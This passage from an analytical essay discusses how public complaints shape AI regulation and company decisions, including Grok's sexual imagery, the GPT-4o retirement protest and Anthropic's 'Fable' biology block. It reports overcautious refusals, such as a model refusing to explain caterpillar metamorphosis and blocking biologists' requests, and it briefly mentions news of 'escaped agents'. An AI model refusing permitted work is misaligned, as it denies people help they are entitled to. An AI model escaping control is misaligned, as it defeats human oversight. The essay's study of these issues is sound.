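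Her criticism is persuasive, because the existing law already required X to look for this kind of danger. A specific ban may still be useful, because it can cover tools that don't belong to a very large platform, and a regulator doesn't have to argue about whether a company's risk report was thorough enough. But public outrage seems more likely to lead to new rules than to enforcement of old ones. The anger may last only a few weeks, while the Commission's investigation was still open after ten months. Vergnolle adds that the US administration is pressing European regulators to scale back enforcement.

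Virginia is using an older kind of law, consumer protection rules that prohibit businesses from misleading customers. The state argues that X and xAI broke these rules when they promised "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity. It wants up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. If the argument succeeds, states might be able to enforce a company's published safety policy, even if the company wrote it voluntarily.

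That would give companies a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. "We work to reduce harmful content" is much harder to prove false than a promise of zero tolerance. Legislators could prevent this by requiring certain commitments, so that a company couldn't escape liability by publishing a vaguer policy.

### Whether overreach discredits safety rules

Some critics of Fable 5 feared that excessive restrictions would turn people against AI safety in general. Dean Ball made a version of this argument about the hidden safeguard. A user who gets an absurd refusal might stop believing the company's warnings, and then oppose laws based on them.

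The first step is plausible, and some of the reactions to Fable fit it. The Annenberg surveys show little sign of the last step, since opposition to regulation didn't grow after Fable's launch. But so few people use Claude that national opinion would hardly move even if every angry customer changed their mind. The damage could be greater among the researchers and officials whom legislators consult, so surveying them before and after a disputed release would be a better test.

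Companies also can't avoid accusations of overreach just by restricting less. When the British government considered action against X over sexual images of people who had not agreed to them, Musk said it wanted "any excuse for censorship". People who oppose regulation in principle may call even a narrow rule censorship.

Naito, who studied the GPT-4o protest, warns that attachment could also make AI systems harder to regulate. Naito collected 150 posts in Japanese and English from 8 and 9 August 2025. The Japanese posts showed more attachment and mostly described loss, while the English ones contained more anger, criticism and memes. Naito concludes that when people are strongly attached to a model, even a change meant to improve safety can meet fast resistance, which leaves less time to control how the model behaves. Naito suggests that governments might lose the ability to regulate robots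 even earlier if people became attached to them.

The posts don't support a claim that strong, because Naito analysed what people wrote over two days and did not measure whether attached users were less willing to accept regulation. OpenAI had also presented the removal as a way to simplify a menu, so the posters weren't necessarily rejecting a safety measure. Later events support only part of the argument. The protest made OpenAI retreat within days, but the company still moved sensitive conversations to other models that September and retired GPT-4o in February.

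Naito's proposals include gradual transitions, running old and new models side by side for a time, and measuring attachment before it becomes too strong. They don't depend on the larger prediction, and a company could do all three without waiting for a law.

### How far users have reached policymakers

Some GPT-4o users seem to have taken their case to the United Nations. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, says that the #Keep4o movement appears in the database of written submissions to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The post is a supporter's account rather than a UN record. It urges Google not to withdraw another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and argues that AI policy gives too little weight to people without institutional backing or technical credentials.

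If the post is right, the campaign found a way round that obstacle. An entry in the database would still be weak evidence of influence, because organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2026). The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the United Nations plans a second in New York in May 2027. A proposal at the second session on notice periods or access to old models would be better evidence that delegates had taken up the campaign's demands, particularly if it cited the submission.

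Staff can influence their employers more directly. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* came from staff, so it is evidence of dissent inside the industry rather than of a user revolt. That September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. It followed months of news about escaped agents and resignations, and polls in which majorities thought AI was developing too fast. Any of these could have contributed, as could the companies' wish to avoid binding law. The order of events doesn't establish which of them mattered, but complaints about refusals or retired models are less likely causes because the accord dealt with neither.

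### Learning from complaints or giving in to them

When a company reverses a decision after complaints about a release, it may be correcting a mistake or learning to satisfy whoever complains loudest. The reversal alone is consistent with both explanations, so a better test is whether the company behaves differently the next time, before anyone has complained.

OpenAI has a mixed record of giving users notice before it retires models. It gave GPT-4o's users little notice in January, despite Altman's promise, but gave longer notice for o3 and GPT-4.5 a few months later. The company seems to have learned to give more notice, but only after more than one protest.

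The pessimist's account is also hard to reconcile with the outcome for GPT-4o, whose users were among the loudest people in any of these disputes but eventually lost. It fits the first few months better, when Altman kept the model available to paying adults despite saying that it harmed some users. OpenAI may have judged that the benefits were larger, but it was also under pressure from people who wanted the model back, while people who might have been harmed without realising it exerted no pressure.

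The biology retuning is consistent with both accounts, because the loudest complaints were also among the best justified. A refusal to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly is funny enough to spread online and is also an obvious mistake, so Anthropic would have fixed it whether it wanted to improve the classifier or only to stop the jokes. Virologists waited longer, which could be because their complaint was less amusing or because their requests carried more risk.

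Companies can learn a lot from complaints about faults, secrecy and short notice, because the people complaining know what happened to them. Complaints are a much worse guide to how much risk a company should accept. A biologist can show that a block delayed her work by a week, but she can't know whether the same block stopped someone else from making a weapon. If Anthropic loosened it only because she and her colleagues were angry, it would be ignoring any harm the block had prevented.

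In the Grok case, by contrast, public outrage pushed X towards more protection, because the harm was visible and the victims could describe it. The public would be unlikely to apply the same pressure over a biological attack that had not yet happened.

A company could depend less on whoever is angriest by stating in advance what would lead it to change a restriction. Before launching Fable, for instance, Anthropic could have promised to narrow the biology block once a new classifier caught a set share of dangerous requests and wrongly flagged fewer than a set share of biologists' requests. Complaints would then have helped Anthropic find the classifier's mistakes, and outsiders could have checked whether it loosened the block because the classifier had improved.
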